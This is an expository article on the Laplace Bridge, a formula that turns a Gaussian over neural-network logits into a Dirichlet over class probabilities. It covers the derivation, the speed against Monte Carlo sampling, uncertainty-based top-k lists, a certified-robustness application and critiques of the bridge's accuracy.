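# The Laplace Bridge for fast predictive uncertainty in neural network classifiers

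## The problem and the formula

The Laplace Bridge is a formula that converts a Gaussian distribution over a classifier's logits into a Dirichlet distribution over its class probabilities. Logits are the $K$ real numbers a neural network computes, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, proposed using the formula in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed weights. Such networks usually need random sampling to turn uncertain weights into class probabilities, and the bridge replaces that sampling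 with a few lines of arithmetic.

### What one softmax output leaves out

An ordinary classifier returns one probability vector for each input. In a blog post about the paper, Hobbhahn (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that puts 75 percent on "dog". The training data may firmly support that figure, because about a quarter of similar images show something else. Or the figure may be close to a guess, and a slightly different training set would have led to 50 or 95 percent. The output is 75 percent in both cases. A doctor using a skin-cancer classifier would want to know which case applies, since a poorly supported estimate is a reason to have a human look again.

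In an early version of the paper, Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Dirichlet distributions, with parameters $(2,2,6)$ and $(11,11,51)$, chosen because they share a mode. When every parameter exceeds one, the mode of a Dirichlet is $(\alpha_k-1)/(\sum_l\alpha_l-K)$, which gives $(1/7,1/7,5/7)$ for both. A network that reported only the most likely probability vector would therefore return the same answer for both. But the probability of the third class has a standard deviation of about 0.15 under $(2,2,6)$ and only about 0.05 under $(11,11,51)$. The mean of a Dirichlet is $\alpha_k/\sum_l\alpha_l$, so the third class has an average probability of 0.60 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. Spread therefore matters even to someone who wants a single number, because averaging over a wide distribution makes that number less confident.

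### From trained weights to class probabilities

To get a distribution over probabilities, one starts with a distribution over weights. A common way to build it is the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated density with a Gaussian centred on the density's peak. The curvature at the peak sets the covariance, so the Gaussian is narrower in directions where the log density falls off more steeply. For a neural network, the peak is at the trained weights, so the method works on a network that is already trained.

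Doing this for every weight is expensive, since the curvature matrix of a network with millions of weights is far too large to invert exactly. Hobbhahn and colleagues mostly use a last-layer Laplace approximation, which freezes everything except the final weight matrix $W$. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector that the frozen layers compute from an input $x$. The logits are then $z=W\phi(x)$. This is linear in $W$, so a Gaussian over $W$ gives a Gaussian over $z$ with no further approximation. Its mean is $\mu=W_{\text{MAP}}\,\phi(x)$, the logits of the ordinary trained network. In one common factorised version its covariance is

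$$\Sigma=\left(\phi(x)^\top V\phi(x)\right)U,$$

where $U$ is a $K\times K$ matrix over classes and $V$ is a matrix over features. The input enters the covariance only through the number $\phi(x)^\top V\phi(x)$, which grows when the features are large or point in directions that the training data rarely covered.

Treating only the last layer this way has theoretical support. ReLU networks, the most common kind, become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved for two classes that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone keeps confidence far from the data below a limit smaller than one, because the standard deviation of the logit eventually grows in proportion to its mean. For more than two classes, their evidence is experimental.

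The last step is the hard one. The predictive probability of class $k$ is the softmax averaged over the Gaussian:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\int \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{z_l}}\;\mathcal N(z\mid\mu,\Sigma)\,dz .$$

The average of the numerator $e^{z_k}$ under a Gaussian has a closed form, $e^{\mu_k+\Sigma_{kk}/2}$. But the denominator is a sum of exponentials of all $K$ logits, so the integrand is no longer the exponential of a quadratic, and the integral does not split into $K$ separate ones. Even with two classes, where the problem reduces to averaging a logistic curve over a one-dimensional Gaussian, there is in general no closed form. Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021) write that the softmax of a Gaussian variable "has no useful analytic form", and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, starts from the same problem.

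Applying the softmax to the mean logits avoids the integral but ignores their uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits has mean 2 and standard deviation 4. The softmax of the mean gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, while the average of the softmax gives it about 0.68.

The usual remedy is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many logit vectors from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each one and averages the results. With $M$ draws, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The bridge replaces only this step and leaves the training, the weights and the Gaussian over the logits unchanged.

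### Deriving the bridge

The derivation runs backwards relative to its use. It begins with a Dirichlet, finds the Gaussian that fits it best near its peak, and then solves for the Dirichlet. The Dirichlet density over a probability vector $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma\left(\sum_k\alpha_k\right)}{\prod_k\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^{\alpha_k-1}.$$

A direct Laplace approximation of this density often fails. Probabilities lie between zero and one, but a Gaussian extends over the whole real line, so it puts some of its mass on impossible values. Worse, if some $\alpha_k$ is below one, the density goes to infinity as $\pi_k$ approaches zero. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with the two-class Dirichlet, also known as the Beta distribution, at parameters $(0.8, 0.9)$. Its density rises towards both ends and has no peak in between where a Gaussian could be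 centred.

*Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) showed that the approximation can improve if one first rewrites the density in terms of logits, with $\pi_k(z)=e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the $K$ logits have only $K-1$ effective degrees of freedom. Requiring the logits to sum to zero makes the change of variable well defined.

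A density picks up a factor when its variable changes, because the new coordinates stretch some regions and squeeze others. The factor is the determinant of the matrix of derivatives. Take the first $K-1$ logits as free coordinates, with the last one equal to minus their sum. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\pi_i}{\partial z_j}=\pi_i\left(\delta_{ij}-\pi_j+\pi_K\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is one if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. Pulling $\pi_i$ out of each row leaves the identity matrix minus a matrix of rank one, whose determinant is $1-\sum_{j<K}(\pi_j-\pi_K)=K\pi_K$. The full determinant is therefore $K\prod_k\pi_k$. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by it raises each exponent by one, so the "$-1$" disappears:

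$$p(z\mid\alpha)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(z)^{\alpha_k}.$$

That small change fixes the missing peak. Up to a constant, the log density is

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\log\pi_k(z)=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k-\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\Big)\log\sum_l e^{z_l}.$$

The paper's appendix omits the logarithm on the left but then uses the correct curvature. The first term on the right is linear in $z$ and the second subtracts a convex function, so the right side is concave. It has exactly one peak on the zero-sum plane as long as every $\alpha_k$ is positive. For example, the Beta distribution with parameters $(0.8,0.9)$ becomes a single hump.

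Setting the derivative $\alpha_k-\left(\sum_l\alpha_l\right)\pi_k$ to zero puts the peak at $\pi_k=\alpha_k/\sum_l\alpha_l$. This is the *mean* of the original Dirichlet, and it differs from the mode in the original coordinates: peaks move when coordinates change. Since $z_k$ equals $\log\alpha_k$ plus a constant, and the logits must sum to zero, the Gaussian's mean is

$$\mu_k=\log\alpha_k-\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\log\alpha_l .$$

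For the covariance, the curvature at the peak is the matrix with entries $\delta_{kl}\alpha_k-\alpha_k\alpha_l/\sum_u\alpha_u$. It has no ordinary inverse, because it is flat in the direction that shifts all logits together. On the zero-sum plane it does have one. One way to write it down is to start from the diagonal matrix with entries $1/\alpha_k$, subtract each row's average and each column's average, and add back the overall average:

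$$\Sigma_{kl}=\delta_{kl}\frac1{\alpha_k}-\frac1K\left[\frac1{\alpha_k}+\frac1{\alpha_l}-\frac1K\sum_{u=1}^{K}\frac1{\alpha_u}\right].$$

Large parameters give small variances, as one would hope, since a Dirichlet with large parameters is tightly concentrated.

### Going back, and why the inverse is only a pseudo-inverse

A Bayesian network supplies $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and needs $\alpha$. The formula for the mean can be rearranged to $\alpha_k=g\,e^{\mu_k}$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of all the parameters. So the logit means already fix the *ratios* between the parameters, and only the overall size $g$ is missing. That has to come from the variances. On the diagonal the covariance formula is

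$$\Sigma_{kk}=\frac1{\alpha_k}\left(1-\frac2K\right)+\frac1{K^2}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\frac1{\alpha_l}.$$

Substituting $1/\alpha_l=e^{-\mu_l}/g$, solving for $g$ and multiplying by $e^{\mu_k}$ gives the formula that the network actually uses:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1{\Sigma_{kk}}\left(1-\frac2K+\frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-\mu_l}\right).$$

For $\alpha=(2,2,6)$, the round trip starts with the logarithms 0.693, 0.693 and 1.792. Their average is 1.059, so $\mu\approx(-0.366,-0.366,0.732)$. The reciprocals of the parameters sum to 1.167, and the variances are about $(0.296,0.296,0.185)$. Going back, $\sum_l e^{-\mu_l}\approx3.365$. For the first class, the bracket is $0.333+0.693\times3.365/9\approx0.593$, and dividing by 0.296 gives about 2. For the third, it is $0.333+2.080\times3.365/9\approx1.111$, and dividing by 0.185 gives about 6. Without rounding, the formula returns $(2,2,6)$ exactly.

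This exactness checks the algebra but doesn't show that the Gaussian fits the Dirichlet well. We can measure the fit because the exact variance of a Dirichlet's zero-sum logits is known. It comes from replacing each $1/\alpha_k$ in the covariance formula with the trigamma function of $\alpha_k$.

| Dirichlet parameters | Logit means from the bridge | Variances from the bridge | Exact variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
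| (2, 2, 6) | −0.366, −0.366, 0.732 | 0.296, 0.296, 0.185 | 0.378, 0.378, 0.224 |
| (11, 11, 51) | −0.511, −0.511, 1.023 | 0.053, 0.053, 0.029 | 0.055, 0.055, 0.030 |

The Gaussian's variances are about a fifth too small for the spread-out distribution but within about 4 percent of the correct values for the concentrated one. The Laplace approximation describes a distribution near its peak, so it is most accurate when nearly all the mass is there.

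Converting a Gaussian to a Dirichlet and back does not generally recover the original Gaussian. A Gaussian over $K$ logits has $K$ means and $K(K+1)/2$ distinct variances and covariances. For ten classes that makes 65 parameters, while a Dirichlet has only ten. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore call the formula a pseudo-inverse. It discards every off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, so it cannot represent, for example, a positive correlation between the logits for "laptop" and "notebook". The formula also assumes that the logits sum to zero, which a real network's logits need not do. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore first condition the Gaussian on a zero sum, a step known as the zero-sum correction. With $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, this replaces $\mu$ by $\mu-\Sigma\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top\mu/(\mathbf1^\top\Sigma\mathbf1)$ and $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma-\Sigma\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top\Sigma/(\mathbf1^\top\Sigma\mathbf1)$.

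Even then, each of the $K$ variances gives its own value for the overall size $g$. These values agree if the Gaussian came from a Dirichlet. Otherwise they conflict, and the formula uses a different value for each class. For example, for a zero-sum Gaussian over three logits with all means at zero and variances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the formula gives $\alpha\approx(6.7,3.3,1.7)$. The mean of this Dirichlet puts 0.57 on the first class and 0.14 on the third, while the true average of the softmax is close to one third for each class. Mapping the Dirichlet forward again gives logit means of $(0.69,0,-0.69)$ instead of the original zeros. So the formula is an exact inverse for a narrow family of Gaussians and a heuristic for the rest. How well the heuristic works depends on the Gaussians that trained networks produce, and it is known to work poorly when variances are large.

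### Two Laplace approximations, and who did what

The method uses two separate Laplace approximations. The first fits a Gaussian to the distribution over the network's *weights* and must be computed for each trained network. The second, inside the bridge, fits a Gaussian to a *Dirichlet* written in logits. MacKay already derived the formula for this one, so nobody needs to repeat the derivation. The bridge does not depend on the first approximation. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out in a footnote that the bridge accepts any mean and covariance over logits, including ones from variational inference (which fits the Gaussian by optimisation) or from the moments of Monte Carlo samples. They chose Laplace for the weights because it is fast and works on pre-trained networks.

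The map from Dirichlet to Gaussian comes from a 1998 note by MacKay, which compared two coordinate systems for models with probabilities as parameters and found that the softmax coordinates could improve on the traditional ones. Philipp Hennig derived the inverse in 2010, during a PhD under MacKay at Cambridge, and it was published as a side result in *Kernel Topic Models* (Hennig, Stern and colleagues, 2012). Topic models describe each document as a mixture of topics, traditionally with a Dirichlet over the mixture weights. The 2012 model predicts those weights from features of the document by Gaussian process regression, so its inference has to convert between Gaussians and Dirichlets. The name was in use by 2013, when the outline of a recorded talk on the model, also called *Kernel Topic Models*, included a part headed "The Laplace Bridge". Hobbhahn's blog post prints the two formulas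 under the wrong names, with the inverse attributed to MacKay and the forward map to Hennig.

The deep-learning paper appeared as a preprint on 2 March 2020. After several resubmissions and some substantial changes, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in August 2022. According to its contributions statement, Hennig had the original idea and supervised the work. Hobbhahn wrote the code, made the figures and wrote most of the text. Agustinus Kristiadi supervised throughout and helped with the rebuttal to reviewers.

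## The case for replacing sampling with the bridge

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that sampling can take up most of a Bayesian network's prediction time, and that the bridge's formula can replace it with very little computation. They found the bridge's accuracy comparable to that of sampling on out-of-distribution data. In an early version of the paper, they also report that the two methods performed the same on rotated handwritten digits. If the quality is similar, the faster method is the better choice.

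### Counting operations

Sampling from a Gaussian with a full $K\times K$ covariance starts with factorising the covariance as $LL^\top$, which takes on the order of $K^3$ operations. Each sample is then $\mu+L\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a vector of $K$ independent standard normal numbers, and the multiplication takes on the order of $K^2$ operations. Drawing $M$ samples therefore takes about $K^3+MK^2$ operations. The bridge computes the sum $\sum_l e^{-\mu_l}$ once and then does a few operations for each class, so it takes on the order of $K$ operations. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1000 classes, drawing 100 samples takes roughly a billion operations, while the bridge takes a few thousand.

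This count somewhat overstates the bridge's advantage. With the factorised last-layer covariance, the class matrix $U$ only has to be factorised once for all inputs. With a diagonal covariance, drawing a sample takes only order $K$ operations. The zero-sum correction also needs the row sums of the covariance, which take order $K^2$ operations for a full matrix unless they are computed from $U$ in advance. The bridge still takes less computation than drawing many samples, because even when sampling is fastest, the bridge takes about as much computation as a single sample.

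### How many samples the bridge is worth

With enough samples, sampling is always more accurate than the bridge, because its error keeps shrinking as $M$ grows while the bridge's error is fixed. To find how many samples this takes, Hobbhahn and colleagues took three Gaussians over three logits. For each one, they drew 100,000 samples, applied the softmax and treated the result as the true distribution. They then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, to compare the true distribution with the bridge's Dirichlet and with histograms built from fewer samples. Sampling needed between 750 and 10,000 samples to match the bridge, and took at least 100 times as long.

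This is the strongest number in the paper, but it concerns the whole density. A histogram takes many samples because each cell needs its own share, whereas a prediction needs only the mean, to which every sample contributes. Even for the spread-out Dirichlet $(2,2,6)$, 100 samples give the third class's mean with a standard error of about 0.015, which is enough for many purposes. Someone who wanted the density could probably use far fewer draws by fitting a Dirichlet to the samples' mean and variance instead of building a histogram.

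The distinction affected the paper's main claims. In the early version, Hobbhahn and colleagues used the density experiment to justify a baseline of 1000 samples in their out-of-distribution tests, although those tests used only the mean. They reported that the bridge was about 400 times faster. The published version uses 100 samples.

### Time for a whole prediction

The network still has to compute the logits before this last step. Hobbhahn and colleagues timed both parts for a ResNet-18 image classifier on the full test set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The forward pass took 0.300 seconds. The last two columns below follow from their timings.

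| Last step | Time for last step | Time for whole prediction | Speed-up from using the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 samples | 4.712 s | 5.012 s | 16 times |
| 100 samples | 0.488 s | 0.788 s | 2.5 times |
| 10 samples | 0.059 s | 0.359 s | 1.15 times |
| Laplace Bridge | 0.013 s | 0.313 s | – |

For the last step alone, the bridge is about 360, 38 and 4.5 times faster than sampling. Sampling takes a fixed time of about 0.012 seconds, plus about 0.005 seconds per sample. A single sample would therefore take about 0.016 seconds, slightly longer than the bridge, which agrees with the operation count.

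The practical gain therefore depends almost entirely on how many samples one would otherwise draw, with a large speed-up over 1000 samples and almost none over 10. The absolute times are also small, since drawing 1000 samples takes about half a millisecond per image, averaged over the 10,000-image test set. Hobbhahn argues in his blog post that such differences could matter in a self-driving car, though he later added that faster sampling leaves the bridge with almost no practical use. The relative gain would shrink with a bigger network, because the forward pass would take longer, and grow with more classes, because each sample would take longer to draw.

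Preparing the Gaussian adds little to the training time. Training the ResNet-18 took 71 minutes and 30 seconds, and computing the curvature for the Laplace approximation, which sampling also requires, took another 29 seconds.

### What a Dirichlet adds

Besides speed, the bridge offers a distribution with simple formulas. Write $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the parameters, so that the mean is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. The variance of class $k$'s probability is

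$$\mathrm{Var}[\pi_k]=\frac{\alpha_k(\alpha_0-\alpha_k)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)},$$

and the probability of class $k$ on its own follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_0-\alpha_k$. To merge several classes, one adds their parameters. For example, if a classifier has a separate class for each breed of dog, the distribution of the probability that an image shows any dog takes one addition per breed.

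Hobbhahn and colleagues contrast this with the Monte Carlo average, a single probability vector, which isn't enough to answer such questions. But one can answer them by keeping the samples behind the average, adding up the dog probabilities in each, and looking at the spread of the totals. The Dirichlet's advantage is that it avoids this work and directly gives extreme percentiles, where few samples would fall.

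This simplicity limits how the Dirichlet can represent uncertainty. Once the means are fixed, the single number $\alpha_0$ determines every variance, so two classes with the same mean probability must also have the same variance. In an early version of their paper, Hobbhahn and colleagues proved that the Dirichlet's variance for a class rises with the variance of its logit if $\alpha_k$ is large enough relative to the other parameters. This condition requires a mean probability above roughly one third for a concentrated Dirichlet, and above nearly one half for a very spread-out one. For less likely classes the effect reverses, because a more uncertain logit lowers $\alpha_k$, which pushes the class's probability towards zero and makes the Dirichlet more certain about it.

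### Lists of varying length

The paper's main demonstration of the Dirichlet is a rule for deciding how many classes to return. Researchers often score ImageNet classifiers by whether the right class is among the top five. Five is too many when the network is sure, and too few when it can't tell ten species of fish apart. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead let the length depend on the uncertainty:

1. Sort the classes by $\alpha_k$ and put the top class on the list.
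2. Find the 2.5th percentile of the top class's Beta distribution.
3. Find the 97.5th percentile of the next class's Beta distribution. If it is higher than the value from step 2, the two distributions overlap, so add the class and repeat this step with the following one. Otherwise stop.

For four classes with $\alpha=(50,40,6,4)$, the top class has a mean probability of 0.50 and a 2.5th percentile of about 0.40. The second has a mean of 0.40 and a 97.5th percentile of about 0.50, so the rule includes it. The third has a 97.5th percentile of only about 0.11, so the rule stops at two classes. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the means unchanged but narrows the distributions. The top class's 2.5th percentile rises to about 0.47 and the second's 97.5th percentile falls to about 0.43, so their intervals no longer overlap and the rule returns one class.

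On ImageNet, a DenseNet classifier had a top-1 accuracy of 0.744. With the rule, the list contained the right class more than 85 percent of the time and averaged fewer than three classes. About 40,000 of the 50,000 images got a single class, according to Hobbhahn. In the early version, the rule compared each class with the one just above it instead of with the top class, and Hobbhahn and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.797 with an average of 1.688 classes. The change of rule can't explain the rise from 0.797 to more than 85 percent. Any class that overlaps with the top class also overlaps with the one just above it, so with the same Dirichlets and threshold, the new rule never returns a longer list. The Dirichlets or the threshold must also have changed.

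Comparing these results with top-1 accuracy says little, since longer lists catch the right class more often whatever rule produces them. A fairer comparison is with fixed lists of the same average length, and with conformal prediction. A conformal method starts from any rule whose lists grow as one turns up a setting. It tries the rule on labelled images that the network did not train on, and picks the smallest setting at which the lists contain the right class often enough, say 90 percent of the time. New images from the same source then get at least that coverage on average, although the guarantee doesn't hold for each kind of image separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested a version that penalises long lists. They measured how long the lists had to be on ImageNet to reach 90 percent coverage:

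| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Average length, fixed lists | Average length, conformal lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.771 | 2.84 | 2.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.761 | 3.14 | 2.57 |
| VGG-16 | 0.716 | 4.75 | 3.54 |

The bridge's DenseNet has an accuracy of 0.744 with one class, which falls between the last two. Interpolating suggests that it would need about 3.7 classes with fixed lists and 2.9 with conformal ones to reach 90 percent. Each class added to a fixed list normally raises accuracy by less than the one before, so a fixed list of three should do at least as well as a straight line from 0.744 at one class to 0.90 at 3.7 classes, which gives about 0.86. Fixed lists of three would therefore probably match the bridge's "over 0.85 with fewer than three", and conformal lists would probably beat it. This estimate is rough because the paper gives only bounds for the bridge, but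 the ImageNet result still isn't evidence that the Dirichlet improves the lists.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it would. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, asked which rule makes the fewest errors for a given average list length. Ties aside, the best rule includes every class whose probability exceeds a threshold shared by all images, regardless of the spread of the Dirichlet. Each included class lengthens a list by one, and its probability is the chance that it is the right answer, so the lists should contain the classes with the highest probabilities across all images.

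In the worked example, both Dirichlets have mean probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04, so a threshold rule treats them alike. The bridge's overlap test drops the second class when the Dirichlet is narrow, although that class is still right 40 percent of the time if the probabilities are accurate. The test checks how certain it is which class is *most likely*, but a user who wants the right answer on the list needs to know how likely the other classes are. The Dirichlet could still help by giving better mean probabilities, but so could any other good approximation of the mean.

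### A use in certified robustness

Others have since adopted the bridge. *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, includes it as an alternative to sampling. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) use it more ambitiously in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They aim to guarantee that no small change to an image, even one an attacker has chosen, can change the classifier's answer.

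The standard method, randomised smoothing, has the network classify many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top class wins with probability at least $p>1/2$, the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same for any change to the image of length up to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. But getting a reliable lower bound on $p$ usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per image. The network also normally has to train on noisy images, or it will misclassify most of the noisy copies.

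Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) replaces the noisy forward passes with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the features would respond to small changes in the pixels. It treats that response as linear to compute the covariance that the noise would cause in the logits, then adds the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. The bridge turns the resulting Gaussian into a Dirichlet. LBS then draws 100,000 probability vectors from the Dirichlet, counts how often the top class has the highest probability, and computes a lower confidence bound on $p$ from the count.

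Lin and colleagues report the results below for noise of $\sigma=0.5$. Each percentage is the share of test images that the method classifies correctly with a guarantee at the given radius. UCAN is the strongest competing method in their comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | Time per image | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
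| Standard smoothing, no noise in training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 9.8 s | 0.4% | 0.2% | 123.5 s |
| Standard smoothing, noise in training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 9.8 s | 56.5% | 45.4% | 123.5 s |
| UCAN, noise in training | 83.3% | 78.4% | 9.4 s | 65.3% | 58.9% | 121.6 s |
| LBS, no noise in training | 85.4% | 81.1% | 0.7 s | 67.0% | 58.2% | 10.8 s |

The speedup is larger on small devices, which can't run many forward passes in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time per image for a small network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the time for a ResNet-110 fell by a factor of 33.

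However, the confidence bound covers only the error of sampling from the Dirichlet. It bounds how often the top class wins *under the Dirichlet*, and with enough draws it becomes tight even if the Dirichlet is badly wrong. The guarantee requires a bound on how often the real network picks that class under noise. The confidence bound doesn't include the errors from the linear approximation of the network, the Gaussian approximation of the logits or the bridge. The linear approximation is supposed to hold for small noise, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 pixel values, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 28, far more than the radii in the table.

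Lin and colleagues offer a theorem about the bridge's error, which states that the KL divergence between the true distribution of probabilities and the Dirichlet is at most a constant times the size of the logit covariance, plus smaller terms. They never compute the constant or subtract anything for it from the bound on $p$. The proof also assumes a Dirichlet whose mean and covariance both match given values, rather than using the bridge formula. Matching both is generally impossible with only $K$ parameters.

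The result fails for the bridge formula in simple cases. If the covariance of the earlier zero-sum Gaussian with equal means and unequal variances shrinks towards zero, the true probabilities all approach one third, while the Dirichlet concentrates around 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so the divergence grows without limit. The theorem excludes this counterexample only by assuming uniformly bounded curvature, which no distribution that narrows to a point can satisfy.

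The results in the table suggest that the error is large. At radius 0, a method only has to show that the right class wins more than half the time under noise. Without noise in training, standard smoothing could show this for 8.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images by running the network on noisy copies. LBS certified 85.4 percent with the same noise level and the same kind of network. So for at least 77 percent of the images, LBS certified a majority that direct testing did not confirm. With 100,000 samples per image, sampling error can't explain such a gap. Training with noise greatly improves standard smoothing, but it slightly lowered the accuracy that LBS certified. The radius formula applies to classifiers that average over real noise. LBS's own classifier, which picks the largest Dirichlet parameter, doesn't do this, so the formula doesn't justify treating the certificates as applying to that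 classifier instead.

The speed-up also comes almost entirely from replacing the noisy forward passes with a linear approximation, rather than from the bridge. The softmax never changes the order of the classes, so one could draw logits from the Gaussian and count how often each class has the largest. With ten classes, this takes around 100 operations per draw, and it would remove one of the three approximations.

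## The case that the bridge is too inaccurate

The bridge's speed doesn't help much if its probabilities are far from those sampling would give. A calculation with three classes shows that they can be. In 2022, Hobbhahn himself advised most people against using the method.

### A mean that ignores the variance

Take three classes whose logits are independent, with means $\mu=(-1,2,-1)$ and the same variance $s$. The means already sum to zero, and $\sum_l e^{-\mu_l}\approx5.572$. The bracket in the bridge formula is then about 4.908 for the second class and 0.561 for each of the others, so

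$$\alpha\approx\frac1s\,(0.561,\;4.908,\;0.561).$$

The Dirichlet's mean for the second class is $4.908/(4.908+2\times0.561)\approx0.814$. The variance cancels out of this ratio, so the bridge gives 0.814 however uncertain the logits are.

The true average of the softmax does depend on $s$. It approaches 0.909, the softmax of the mean logits, as $s$ shrinks to zero, and falls towards 1/3 as $s$ grows and the means matter less. Numerical integration gives about 0.84 at $s=1$ and 0.60 at $s=10$. The bridge is therefore underconfident here when the variance is small and overconfident when it is large.

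In an early version of the paper, Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated the bridge with these same means and variances of 10, 1 and 0.1. Hobbhahn writes of a similar illustration that the bridge successfully maps the change in uncertainty. It does capture the change in spread, since the Dirichlet parameters grow a hundredfold as $s$ falls from 10 to 0.1, but the Dirichlet's mean doesn't change.

The error at small variances arises because this Gaussian doesn't correspond to any Dirichlet. A Dirichlet with these logit means would give the second logit less than half the variance of the others, but here the three variances are equal and stay equal as $s$ shrinks. The error therefore remains, so the example is another exception to the theorem of Lin and colleagues.

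This underconfidence can get much worse with more classes. Suppose there are 100 classes with equal variance $s$, and one logit exceeds all the others by 8. The softmax of the mean logits gives that class 0.97, but the bridge gives it 0.24, again for every variance. This happens because the constant $1-2/K$ in the formula gives each of the other 99 classes a parameter of at least $0.98/s$, however low its logit, and together they outweigh the top class.

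With two classes, the constant is zero. Two logits that sum to zero must also have equal variances, so $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $e^{\mu_k}$, and the Dirichlet's mean is exactly the softmax of the mean logits. The Bayesian treatment therefore changes nothing for someone who uses only the mean. In the earlier example of a logit gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 4, the bridge gives a probability of 0.88, while the true average is 0.68.

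This also removes the limit on confidence that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved for two classes, because that limit depends on averaging over the Gaussian. Hobbhahn and colleagues saw the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, where the bridge was overconfident far from the data, like the ordinary network.

### Why large variances cause trouble

Hobbhahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the formula for $\alpha_k$. The variance enters only through the factor $1/\Sigma_{kk}$, while the mean enters through an exponential, so the mean dominates when both are large. With sampling, a large variance dominates the mean instead.

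They also point out that a Dirichlet with very small parameters is asymmetric even when written in logits, so a Gaussian fits it poorly. For example, with three classes and every parameter at 0.1, the bridge gives each logit a variance of 6.7, while the exact value is 67.6. In the other direction, the bridge turns a logit variance of 6.7 into parameters of 0.1, but a Dirichlet with that variance has parameters of about a third.

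Hennig and colleagues judged the approximation very good for large parameters and still good for parameters below one. But for the Beta distribution with parameters $(0.8,0.9)$, the Gaussian's variance is already about 44 percent too small. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024), which fits Gaussians to a related distribution, also reports that the fit is often poor when the parameters are small. *laplax* states, by contrast, that the bridge often gives the best calibrated probabilities when variances are large. The examples above are evidence against this, at least for the bridge without further correction.

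### The zero-sum correction

The paper makes two corrections before applying the formula. The first deals with the assumption that the logits sum to zero. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and we learn that $Az=y$, then $z$ is still Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$\mu+\Sigma A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(y-A\mu),\qquad \Sigma-\Sigma A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\Sigma .$$

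Setting $A=\mathbf1^\top$ and $y=0$ gives the zero-sum correction. The inverse becomes a simple division because $\mathbf1^\top\Sigma\mathbf1$, the variance of the sum of the logits, is a single number. The correction removes noise that moves all the logits up or down together, which would inflate every $\Sigma_{kk}$ in the bridge formula without affecting the softmax. As *Laplace Redux* (2021) notes, the formula ignores correlations between logits, so any correction for them has to be made before applying it. In the three-class example, the zero-sum correction reduces the variances from $s$ to $2s/3$ and leaves the answer at 0.814.

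However, conditioning on a zero sum can change the prediction, unlike subtracting the average logit. For independent logits with means $(3,0,0)$ and variances 4, 1 and 1, subtracting the average gives means of $(2,-1,-1)$, which keeps the gap of 3 and a softmax of 0.909 for the first class. Conditioning gives $(1,-0.5,-0.5)$, which halves the gap and lowers the softmax to 0.69. The shift depends only on the ratios of the variances, so it would be just as large if all of them were tiny. Replacing $\mu$ by $C\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by $C\Sigma C$, with $C=I-\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top/K$, would enforce the zero sum without affecting the softmax.

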